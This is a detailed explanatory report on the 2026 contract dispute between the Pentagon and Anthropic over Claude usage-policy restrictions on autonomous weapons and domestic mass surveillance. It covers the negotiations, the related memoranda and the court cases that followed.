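# The Pentagon and Anthropic deadlock over military AI safeguards, January 2026

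## What was the January 2026 deadlock, and who was on each side?

The Pentagon and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, were deadlocked over contract terms. Anthropic's terms barred the US Department of Defense from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted terms that allowed every lawful use. By the end of January 2026, neither side would give way.

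The public learned of the standstill from Reuters' *Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use, sources say* (2026). Reuters filed the story on 29 January, and other outlets carried it the next day. Three anonymous sources said the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over safeguards that would stop the government from using Anthropic's technology to target weapons autonomously and to conduct surveillance inside the United States. Six anonymous sources said talks under a contract worth up to $200 million had reached a standstill. Reuters did not say whether the three were among the six.

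Anthropic did not confirm a standstill. It told Reuters that the government used its AI extensively for national security work and that the company was in "productive discussions" with the department about continuing that work. The Pentagon did not immediately reply to a request for comment. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later found, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that the two sides traded emails and draft contract language from early December 2025 until early March 2026. Both accounts could therefore be partly right, since the two sides were still talking in late January but had not agreed on the two uses that mattered most.

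Reuters described the talks as an early test of whether Silicon Valley companies, back in Washington's favor after years of tension, could influence how soldiers and intelligence officers used AI.

Copies of the story differ in their wording. In the fuller text, the safeguards "would prevent" the two uses. In an earlier text, *Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use*, Seetharaman, Jeans and Dastin wrote that the sides were at odds over "potentially eliminating safeguards that might allow" them, which could be misread to mean that the safeguards allowed these uses. The plain sense is that Anthropic's safeguards forbade both uses and the Pentagon wanted the safeguards removed. The earlier text also refers to "weeks of talks", but the fuller text's "extensive talks" fits better because the discussions had begun in the fall of 2025.

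On 16 January, before Reuters reported on the dispute, the Semafor article *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026) said that tension had been building for weeks. Hegseth had just complained in public about AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", and a person familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that the remark was about Anthropic. Reuters later reported what the two sides disagreed about and that the disagreement had stalled their talks.

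### The Pentagon's side

"The Pentagon" is the usual shorthand for the Department of Defense. The department has also had a secondary name, "Department of War", since an executive order of 5 September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Most of the documents in the dispute use the newer name.

Anthropic came into conflict with a policy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out in the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum (2026), dated 9 January. He ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also told senior leaders to accept that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend, so he was in effect telling them to tolerate some misbehavior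 for the sake of speed. According to Albergotti, this statement alarmed AI safety advocates, including some inside Anthropic.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, handled the correspondence with Anthropic. His job under the new strategy was largely to clear obstacles, and Hegseth's memorandum put Michael's office in charge of a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute.

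Department officials told Albergotti in mid-January that the military decides how to use what it buys. They said it does not let the maker of any other technology or weapon decide this, and they saw no reason to treat an AI company differently. By mid-February, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to accept use for "all lawful purposes", even in weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). All four companies had received awards of the same maximum size, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

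### Anthropic's side

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI hoping to build safer AI. Dario Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive, negotiated with Michael and became the public face of the company's refusal.

Anthropic was willing to do military work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published in late February, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had been the first company with leading-edge models to put them on the government's classified networks, and that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party. This is the company's own account, and it had reasons to emphasize its patriotism that week. But Reuters found that Anthropic had spent heavily to win national security business. The company was also preparing to go public, so an open fight with the government came at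 a bad time.

A few days before the Reuters story, Amodei had set out the principle behind the company's position in an essay on a personal blog. Amodei wrote that AI should support national defense except in ways that would make the United States "more like our autocratic adversaries".

Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration were already poor, for reasons that had little to do with weapons. The company had opposed a federal measure to override state AI laws and had barred its models from certain law enforcement work. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's top AI adviser, accused it of "fear-mongering" and of trying to capture its regulators. In the week of the Reuters report, Amodei used the word "horror" to describe the fatal shootings of US citizens who were protesting immigration enforcement in Minneapolis. Steven Feldstein, who studies the military use of AI at the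 Carnegie Endowment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the clash was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". That seems fair, and it makes it harder to tell whether officials objected to Anthropic's terms on principle, disliked the company, or both.

### What a language model does for a military

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text until it can pick out patterns in language and write a response to almost any request. An intelligence analyst might paste in a few hundred pages of reports and ask for a two-page summary, or ask which reports mention the same ship. A staff officer might ask for a first draft of a supply plan. Amodei said the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things.

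Much of the Pentagon's demand for AI is for more ordinary tasks. In December 2025 Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department's staff access to commercial AI. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reported that it opened with Google's Gemini and that Hegseth suggested using it for tasks such as writing documents and doing research. The department first asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions during talks about adding Claude to this platform.

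A language model connected to other software can also search a database, run a program or send a command, then use the result to choose its next step without waiting for a person. A model working this way is called an agent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that models like Claude sometimes give answers their developers did not want or repeat mistaken judgments from their training text, and that the danger grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision. An analyst who reads a bad summary may catch the error, but there may be nobody in a position to catch it in time if a model is choosing targets or sorting through millions of people's records.

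### The usage policy and the two restrictions

An AI company's usage policy sets out the purposes for which customers agree not to use its model. Anthropic had one policy for ordinary commercial customers and a looser one for the military. The district court found that, by January 2026, the military policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, certain kinds of intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations (breaking into or disrupting an adversary's computers).

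The military version had prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans" from the start. The press often called these prohibitions red lines. Both are narrower than they sound in short news reports. Reuters, for instance, wrote of "U.S. domestic surveillance" without the word "mass", so a reader could have concluded that Anthropic objected to any monitoring inside the country.

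In a February statement, Amodei opposed weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely" and automate both the selection of targets and the attack. Amodei considered partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, acceptable and even vital, and allowed that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defense too. The objection was that current models were not reliable enough, and Amodei said Anthropic had offered to help the department improve them. A restriction on these grounds could lapse once the technology became reliable enough.

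The surveillance restriction is different because better technology makes the problem worse. Amodei supported lawful intelligence work against foreign targets, but he worried that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could combine them into a full picture of any person's life, and do so for a whole population at once. Anthropic also raised reliability, telling the department that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection was to the surveillance itself.

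Some of Reuters' sources said in January that Anthropic had trained its models to avoid steps that might lead to harm, and that the Pentagon would probably need the company's own staff to retool them. If so, a new contract alone would not have given the Pentagon what it wanted. The district court later described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

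### What "any lawful use" means

Hegseth set out the official demand in his January memorandum, which required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Officials and reporters also used "all lawful uses" and "all lawful purposes" to mean the same thing. The version that the department put to Anthropic extended the permission to the department's contractors and subcontractors.

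Under such a clause, US law is the only limit on what the military may do with the model. Defense One (2026), a trade publication, explained that a use of AI would then have to meet the same legal standard as the department's use of force in general. The clause removes the company's own rules, which had applied on top of the law, but it does not make anything lawful that was unlawful before.

The two sides therefore disagreed only about uses that US law permits and Anthropic's policy forbade. They also disputed how many such uses there were. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If Parnell was right about the law, Anthropic's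 surveillance clause banned only what was already illegal, and it is not obvious why officials fought so hard to remove it. Amodei responded that some mass surveillance is legal because the law has not caught up with what AI can do with purchased data.

The Pentagon had a reason to object even to a restriction it never expected to break. Accepting one supplier's ban on a lawful use would concede that suppliers can impose such bans, and the next one might cover something the Pentagon needed in a war. Anthropic's best reply came in an email to Michael on 15 January, in which Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and were not an attempt to second-guess how the department runs its operations.

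### What followed

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and by 3 March Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that its products endangered national security systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*, 2026) and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend a parallel designation under a different law, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. That month the Pentagon's chief technology officer said it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals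 court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

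## What did the contract worth up to $200 million cover?

The two-year contract covered experimental work in which Anthropic was to help the Pentagon find out where AI would be most useful and then build prototypes. Most military use of Claude came through a separate arrangement with Palantir, a data analytics company whose software already ran on classified networks. That arrangement began eight months before the contract.

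The award came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which exists to speed up the department's adoption of data and AI. On 14 July 2025 the office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning work done by AI agents. Doug Matty, who ran the office, expected to use the results in combat, intelligence and everyday administration.

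OpenAI had received its award a month earlier. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in June that the work would range from back-office functions to frontline operations. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the other three awards and uses identical wording for each, saying the company would develop prototypes of "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models, for "warfighting and enterprise domains". The list does not name xAI, but it includes AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, which by elimination must be the entity that signed for xAI.

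In its own announcement, Anthropic said it would build prototypes and fine-tune them, meaning train them further, on the department's data. It would also work with defense experts to anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and exchange performance data and feedback with the department. Anthropic presented its restrictions as a selling point, listing its "strict usage policies" among the reasons Claude was suited to sensitive government work.

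It is not clear how far the work got. In Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in March, the company's lawyers described a project still at an early stage. They wrote that Anthropic had been looking for ways the department could use Claude, that officials had told the company Claude was the best choice for some of the proposals, and that a prototype would come "eventually". But *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), published the same month, reports that the Pentagon was already analyzing imagery and other intelligence data under the $200 million program. Anthropic's lawyers knew the agreement firsthand, so their account is probably the better guide to what it required, but some trial use may have begun by then.

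### What "up to" means

The agreement was a "prototype other transaction agreement". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that this is a legally binding way for the Pentagon to fund research and prototypes without following all the regulations that govern ordinary contracts. The main attraction is speed. CDAO said that using its own purchasing authority for the four awards proved the department could buy "at the speed of emerging technology".

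The $200 million was a ceiling, the most the department could spend under the agreement as signed. The department commits money in smaller amounts, called obligations because each creates a legal duty to pay. When it signed with Anthropic, it obligated $1,999,998, about 1 percent of the ceiling. It obligated the same amount to Google and AIQ Phase, and HigherGov, a company that compiles federal contract data, lists the same figure for OpenAI.

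HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* (2025), last updated a month later on 15 August, still listed the total obligation to Anthropic as $2.0 million. The Pentagon might commit the other $198 million later if it liked the results. It is unclear how much it had paid Anthropic by the time of the dispute, but news reports of a "$200 million contract" gave an inflated idea of what the company had received.

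The end date is also uncertain. HigherGov lists the agreement as running until 14 July 2027, which matches the two years that Anthropic announced, but the department's list gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date. Either way, the agreement was still running when the talks stalled in January 2026.

### How Claude reached the military

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic began preparing for government work in 2023 by seeking security approvals and signing up cloud companies as partners. In the summer of 2024, it put some Claude models on GovCloud, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for US government customers, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*.

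That November, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with AWS. Palantir built Claude into its AI Platform, software that lets customers apply AI models to their own data. It ran Claude in a cloud environment with Impact Level 6 approval, which the Pentagon requires for data classified up to "secret", one step below "top secret". The companies said Claude would help officials process large amounts of data, spot patterns, review documents and make decisions faster, and that officials would keep the authority to decide. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said Palantir was the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified environments.

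In March 2025 the department started using Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic announced Claude Gov publicly on 6 June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), writing that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using the models and that only people working in classified environments could get access. Anthropic had built the models to meet those agencies' requests, which included better handling of classified material, stronger skills in languages that matter to them, and closer analysis of cybersecurity data. Claude Gov also refused fewer requests than the commercial Claude.

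The Pentagon treated the prototype work as separate from everyday access to AI models. In its July announcement, CDAO listed several platforms through which staff could already use commercial models, including an Army service and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting. None of these platforms depended on the new agreements, so the Pentagon could have canceled its $200 million agreement with Anthropic and still had Claude running on its classified networks.

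### Who had agreed to the usage policy

Because Claude usually reached the military through other companies, Anthropic's restrictions did too. The arrangement with Palantir worked roughly like this:

| Link in the chain | What it did | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trained Claude and supplied the model | Wrote the usage policy, with the two restrictions |
| Cloud provider (AWS) | Supplied the secure computing on which Claude ran | Had partnership terms with Anthropic and Palantir |
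| Prime contractor (Palantir) | Built Claude into software for the military | Accepted Anthropic's military usage policy |
| Military user | Worked with Claude inside that software | Got Claude from the contractor, subject to that policy |

A prime contractor holds a contract directly with the government and brings in other suppliers. To get Claude, it had to accept Anthropic's usage policy, and it could not give the military rights it did not have itself, just as a tenant whose lease forbids pets cannot let a subtenant keep a dog. If a military unit had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic could have held the contractor responsible, so the contractor had good reason to make sure its customer followed the policy.

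It is less clear whether the department itself had agreed to the restrictions. The district court wrote that the department's "platform partners" had agreed to the policy, while Anthropic's complaint said that the department "had previously agreed to those same conditions". Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) said more cautiously that the department had used Claude Gov subject to the policy and, as far as Anthropic knew, "did not object", though a year of use without complaint is weaker evidence of consent than a signature.

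Still, officials seem to have accepted that the policy applied to them. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, complained in a memo that the company's leaders had questioned a military use of Claude. He called that use "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service" in Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor, which suggests he thought the terms mattered.

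OpenAI also attached conditions. When it announced its own Pentagon award, it said that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. In the summer of 2025, then, the department was willing to contract with AI companies that set their own rules. Its position changed that fall, during the talks about GenAI.mil.

### The security checks Anthropic passed

Anthropic went through several rounds of government vetting while the two restrictions were in force. The most demanding took 18 months and ended with a Top Secret facility clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the part of the Pentagon that vets contractors. A facility clearance allows a company to work on classified projects. Individual employees need their own clearances, which Anthropic's staff received. The company also says that in 2024 it became the first leading AI developer to work with the Department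 of Energy to test a model in a Top Secret environment.

Other approvals covered the cloud systems that ran Claude. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), dated 11 June, announced that government customers could use Claude for "FedRAMP High" and "Impact Level 4 and 5" work through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. FedRAMP is the government's program for checking the security of cloud products, and High is its strictest grade. Levels 4 and 5 are the Pentagon's grades for sensitive unclassified information, such as personnel records or technical data about weapons. The district court described these approvals as the highest available for unclassified information. The Palantir environment, which had Level 6 approval, handled the secret material.

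Civilian agencies also bought Claude. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose work includes nuclear deterrence, announced in July 2025 that it would offer Claude to more than 10,000 scientists and staff. In August the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, signed an agreement to make Claude available to all three branches for $1. The district court wrote that this agreement covered Claude Gov, but GSA (2025) lists Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government. The GSA is more likely to be right, since Anthropic had limited Claude Gov to people in classified environments. The GSA ended the agreement after the break with Anthropic in February 2026.

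Anthropic has relied heavily on this record, and the court found it persuasive. The department had studied the company for a year and a half, trusted it with secrets and, until 2 March 2026, had never identified it as a possible supply chain risk. That makes it hard to argue that the two restrictions were dangerous in themselves. But clearances and cloud approvals mainly test whether a company can keep the government's information safe, and they do not show that officials thought the usage policy was wise. Michael also wrote in his memorandum that the risk had been "potentially manageable" at first but had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic held to its terms and, in his view, became hostile in the press. A clearance granted before the talks cannot show whether he was right.

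### What each side stood to lose

The agreement was small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which was $14 billion a year in February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million over two years, it would have added about 0.7 percent a year to that revenue. At $14 billion a year, Anthropic took in an amount equal to the initial $2 million roughly every 75 minutes. The agreement would have mattered more in July 2025, when the company was smaller.

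Anthropic's wider government business was worth more, though still a small share of its total revenue. domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse* cites Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who expected annual revenue tied to Defense Department contracts to exceed $150 million and all public sector revenue to approach $500 million in 2026. Annual recurring revenue from public sector customers, meaning what they would pay over a year at the current rate, quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026.

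The serious danger was to Anthropic's sales outside government. Eight of the ten largest US companies used Claude, by Anthropic's count, and many large companies also sell to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon made suppliers certify that they did not use Claude in their work for the department, some would have to choose between Claude and their Pentagon contracts. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, warned that the company could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other firms that depend on Pentagon approval. Insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) spoke of tens of billions of dollars in lost contracts over the coming years. These estimates may be high, since Rao was making the case for a lawsuit and the insiders were anonymous, but the potential losses were clearly many times larger than the contract.

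The Pentagon had little money at stake but stood to lose a lot of capability. In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model available on its classified systems. A senior administration official told Axios that rival models were "just behind" for specialized government work, which would make a sudden switch difficult, and a Pentagon official expected removing Claude to be an enormous pain. Some insiders thought competitors would need months to catch up.

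Canceling the agreement was therefore a weak threat. It would have cost Anthropic at most about 1 percent of its revenue and would not have removed Claude from Palantir's software. The Pentagon could put far more pressure on Anthropic through the thousands of other companies that wanted defense contracts, and by mid-February officials were threatening to do so.

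## How did the talks reach a standstill?

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth turned the Pentagon's demand into written policy, and after that his negotiator had little freedom to accept even those two exceptions.

### The demand to drop all restrictions

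The talks began because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude more widely. In the fall of 2025 it was preparing GenAI.mil, which it built for its 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Until then, most military users had used Claude through Palantir's software. Adding Claude to GenAI.mil would have given almost everyone in the department access to the model, so the two sides had to agree on terms.

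Anthropic later told the appeals court in Washington that the government's position "abruptly changed" in September 2025, when officials first insisted on permission for "all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California said only that the demand came in the fall.

The reason officials changed their minds is uncertain. In an interview for The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, a former Trump administration official said the administration had expanded Anthropic's contract that summer and kept the two restrictions. The official, who had no part in the deal, suspected the change was related to the Senate's confirmation of Emil Michael as under secretary.

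Michael gave his own account on the podcast *Ruthless*, and the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) published a transcript in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. Michael said he took over the department's AI work six months into the job, read the contracts and found "25 pages of restrictions", including bans on using AI for battlefield management and missile defense. If he remembers correctly, the key moment was when he took charge of AI, some time after his confirmation. He also suggested that the Biden administration had signed the terms without reading them. That account is incomplete if the former official is right that the Trump administration renewed the terms.

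Michael's 25 pages better describe the start of the talks than the point where they stalled. By then, Anthropic had agreed to remove most of what he objected to, and the two sides were arguing about two clauses.

Anthropic gave two kinds of reasons for keeping the two limits. In emails that began on 4 December, Amodei told Michael that, judging by its training and testing, Claude was not safe for either use. He wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law did not address. The company also told the district court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". More testing could, at least in principle, resolve the concern about reliability, but it would not persuade a company to abandon its purpose.

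Michael seems to have heard mainly the second reason. He says Anthropic's representatives described the restrictions as reflecting their moral values and cited Claude's "constitution", which describes the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have. He says he answered by asking about the US Constitution.

Either side could have ended the talks. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier. The Pentagon did not accept. Michael explained that it was "single-threaded on this one vendor" and needed time to bring in others. The talks therefore continued, even though neither side was moving on the two remaining restrictions.

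### The missile question

The most damaging exchange took place in early December. According to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), Michael asked Amodei to imagine that hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, were heading for the United States and that Anthropic's models could help stop them. He then asked whether the company would refuse to help because of its ban on autonomous weapons.

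People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Michael was outraged. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had instead offered to exempt missile defense from the ban. A company spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said that "every iteration of our proposed contract language" would have allowed missile defense and similar uses.

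Michael repeated his version in a sworn declaration dated 24 March 2026. He said that Anthropic's leaders had said at a negotiating meeting on 4 December that the department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the company's red lines. He was explaining his accusation, in a memorandum of 2 March, that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

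On the podcast, Michael said he first asked about a swarm of drones attacking a base where a thousand soldiers were asleep. AI would pick out the decoys and aim a laser at the real drones. Anthropic's side thought they could work on that, he said. He then asked about a Chinese hypersonic missile that the military had two minutes to shoot down, and the answer was "call me". Michael said 20 people in the room heard it, including some former soldiers who were furious.

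Anthropic told the appeals court that it had never asked for a role in approving the department's operational decisions. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to restrict those decisions beyond the terms of its usage policy. Her finding weakens the accusation in Michael's memorandum but does not establish what Amodei said in the meeting.

The two accounts may be easier to reconcile than either side admits. Lin noted that Michael's "approval role" came from Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions. Amodei may have meant that the company would be flexible in an emergency, while Michael, thinking of a two-minute window, heard that he would need permission. The two men began exchanging emails and draft clauses on the day of the meeting. Anthropic could have added missile defense to its drafts after Michael reacted badly to Amodei's answer. In that case, its spokesman could be right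 about the drafts and Michael about the conversation, though this is a guess.

The ban also may not have applied to Michael's example. In the podcast version, he mentions "a guy with a joystick" who could take the missile down. Amodei later said the company objected to weapons that take people out of the loop entirely, and a weapon with a person at the controls does not do that.

An exemption for missile defense would probably not have satisfied the Pentagon. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes another email, in which Michael wrote that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. A Pentagon official also complained to Albergotti that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception." Negotiators can list the exceptions they think of, but an enemy may attack in a way that nobody listed. From that point of view,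 every exemption Anthropic offered was further proof that the general rule was wrong. Anthropic could reply that it had found a workable answer to the only emergency the Pentagon raised in which its terms seemed to block a response.

### Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January

The talks then slowed, partly because Amodei fell ill in December, and Michael did not get in touch again until after the holidays (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026, *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*). In the meantime, Hegseth changed the terms on which Michael could negotiate.

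On 9 January the Department of War issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which the law firm Holland & Knight summarized for contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The most important for Anthropic was the department's AI strategy. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth used it to redefine "responsible AI", a phrase the department had used for years for its ethical guidelines.

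Hegseth made two demands under this heading:

- **How models answer.** The department must not use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful. CDAO, its AI office, had 90 days, until 9 April, to create tests of objectivity and make them a primary criterion for buying AI.
- **What users may do.** The department must avoid models whose usage policies limit lawful military work, and must put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts by 8 July.

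Political bias in a model and limits in a usage policy are separate problems. A politically slanted model might give a soldier a false answer, while a usage policy only limits what the customer may do with the answers. Hegseth addressed both in a single paragraph that began with diversity programs and "social ideology", which made a contract term about weapons look like another case of political bias. Trump and Hegseth used similar language when they broke with Anthropic at the end of February.

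The order covered "any" contract for AI services, so it could apply to Palantir's contracts, through which most of the military got Claude, as well as to a new agreement for GenAI.mil. Hegseth made no exception for autonomous weapons or surveillance, and he told CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

He also set out seven "Pace-Setting Projects" for AI that were to show results within six months. One, GenAI.mil, was to offer leading models at every level of classification. Another, Agent Network, was to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. An agent that helps with those steps is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, since a person may still approve each strike. But this work would bring AI much closer to Anthropic's restriction than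 writing summaries does, which helps to explain why officials did not want to negotiate over what the restriction covered.

Before 9 January, Michael could perhaps have accepted two exceptions to get Claude onto GenAI.mil. Afterward, accepting them would have meant asking Hegseth to depart from an order he had just signed. But the memorandum did not force a quick break, because the deadline for the new contract language was six months away.

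### The speech at Starbase

Three days later, on Monday 12 January, Hegseth made the argument publicly in a speech at Starbase, the Texas city where SpaceX builds and launches rockets. The visit was part of what he called his "Arsenal of Freedom" tour, according to *Hegseth calls for use of AI in defense department during Starbase visit* (2026), by the local television station KRGV. Much of the speech was about speed. "Speed wins; speed dominates," he said, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, and he gave CDAO 30 days to decide how to measure how quickly the department put AI into use.

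He then told SpaceX's employees that responsible AI now meant "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department used securely and within the law. Next, according to Gizmodo, he made his remark about models that "won't allow you to fight wars."

Hegseth did not name Anthropic, but Semafor's source and, later, Judge Lin both took his remark to refer to the company. The remark exaggerated how restrictive Anthropic's terms were. Its military policy already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and the armed forces had reportedly used Claude that month in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

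According to Albergotti, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played in the raid. A senior Palantir executive took the question as a sign of disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had expressed any concern. Michael later cited what appears to be the same episode as a reason to distrust the company, but the district court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the use in question. The question to Palantir was weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with an operation, but it understandably worried officials who already believed that the company wanted a say in how they fought.

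Hegseth also used the speech to announce that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, would go live on the department's networks later in January. Musk also runs SpaceX, where Hegseth was speaking. The announcement showed Anthropic that the Pentagon was working to reduce its dependence on a single supplier.

Michael's financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, along with other AI investments, according to The Next Web. These investments are a fair reason to look closely at his conduct, but they do not explain the Pentagon's demand, since the department wanted the same terms from all four AI companies and Hegseth had made them official policy.

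### The emails of 14 and 15 January

Michael wrote to Amodei on 14 January, two days after the speech. The Next Web quotes him as hoping to discuss Amodei's "revised POV", so he seems to have expected Anthropic to change its position over the holidays.

Amodei replied the next day, explaining in detail the guardrails that Anthropic was proposing. He wrote that the company made its proposals with "tremendous respect and deference" for the department's expertise and based them on what it knew about the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An edge case is an unusual situation in which a system may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. He argued that although the Pentagon knew more about war, the limits depended on knowledge of Claude, which Anthropic had more of.

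Anthropic's knowledge of how its model fails was a reasonable argument for the weapons restriction, which rested mostly on reliability. It supported the surveillance restriction less fully, because Anthropic also objected that the law had fallen behind the technology, and knowing how a model fails does not give a company special authority on what the law should be.

Michael had hoped for a new position but received a fuller explanation of the old one. In another of the emails, he called the guardrails "just not workable". According to a person who described the discussions to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he argued more broadly that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say on how it uses the technology. More detail about Claude's failures could not resolve that disagreement, because Michael could have accepted everything Amodei wrote about the model and still refused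 the clause.

News coverage made the correspondence more awkward. Both men complained about "noise", and Amodei was unhappy about public statements from "senior administration officials".

### Amodei's essay

In the last week of January Amodei published a long essay called "The Adolescence of Technology". He had written an optimistic essay about powerful AI, "Machines of Loving Grace", in October 2024, and he meant the new one to complement it by dealing with the risks. The Decoder reports that he described the arrival of powerful AI as a "rite of passage" for humanity and discussed four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens:

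- swarms of fully autonomous weapons
- mass surveillance by AI
- propaganda that AI tailors to one person over a period of years
- AI advisers on strategy, which he called a "virtual Bismarck" after the nineteenth-century German chancellor

The first two closely match the restrictions in Anthropic's contract terms. Amodei wanted democracies to use AI for their defense but to "draw a hard line" against abuses at home, to prevent what he called "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

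Amodei had stressed the limits of the model in his 15 January email to Michael. In the essay, he warned the public of a danger he had played down in the email, that the same technologies, if they worked, could help a government oppress its own citizens. The two arguments are compatible, but an official who read both could fairly conclude that better models would not end the disagreement.

Publishing such an essay in the middle of private talks was a risk. In his March memorandum, Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations, though he was writing about their final weeks. The government also included the essay, which takes up 88 pages, in the documents it gave the court to justify its actions against the company. But Hegseth had taken the dispute public two weeks before the essay appeared, and Amodei had been writing about AI safety since long before the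 dispute began.

### The political quarrel

The talks took place during a wider conflict between Anthropic and the Trump administration. In September 2025, when Anthropic says the Pentagon changed its position, the company and the administration were already at odds because Anthropic's usage policy hindered surveillance work at the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Anthropic had also hired several former Biden administration officials, which Trump's advisers held against it.

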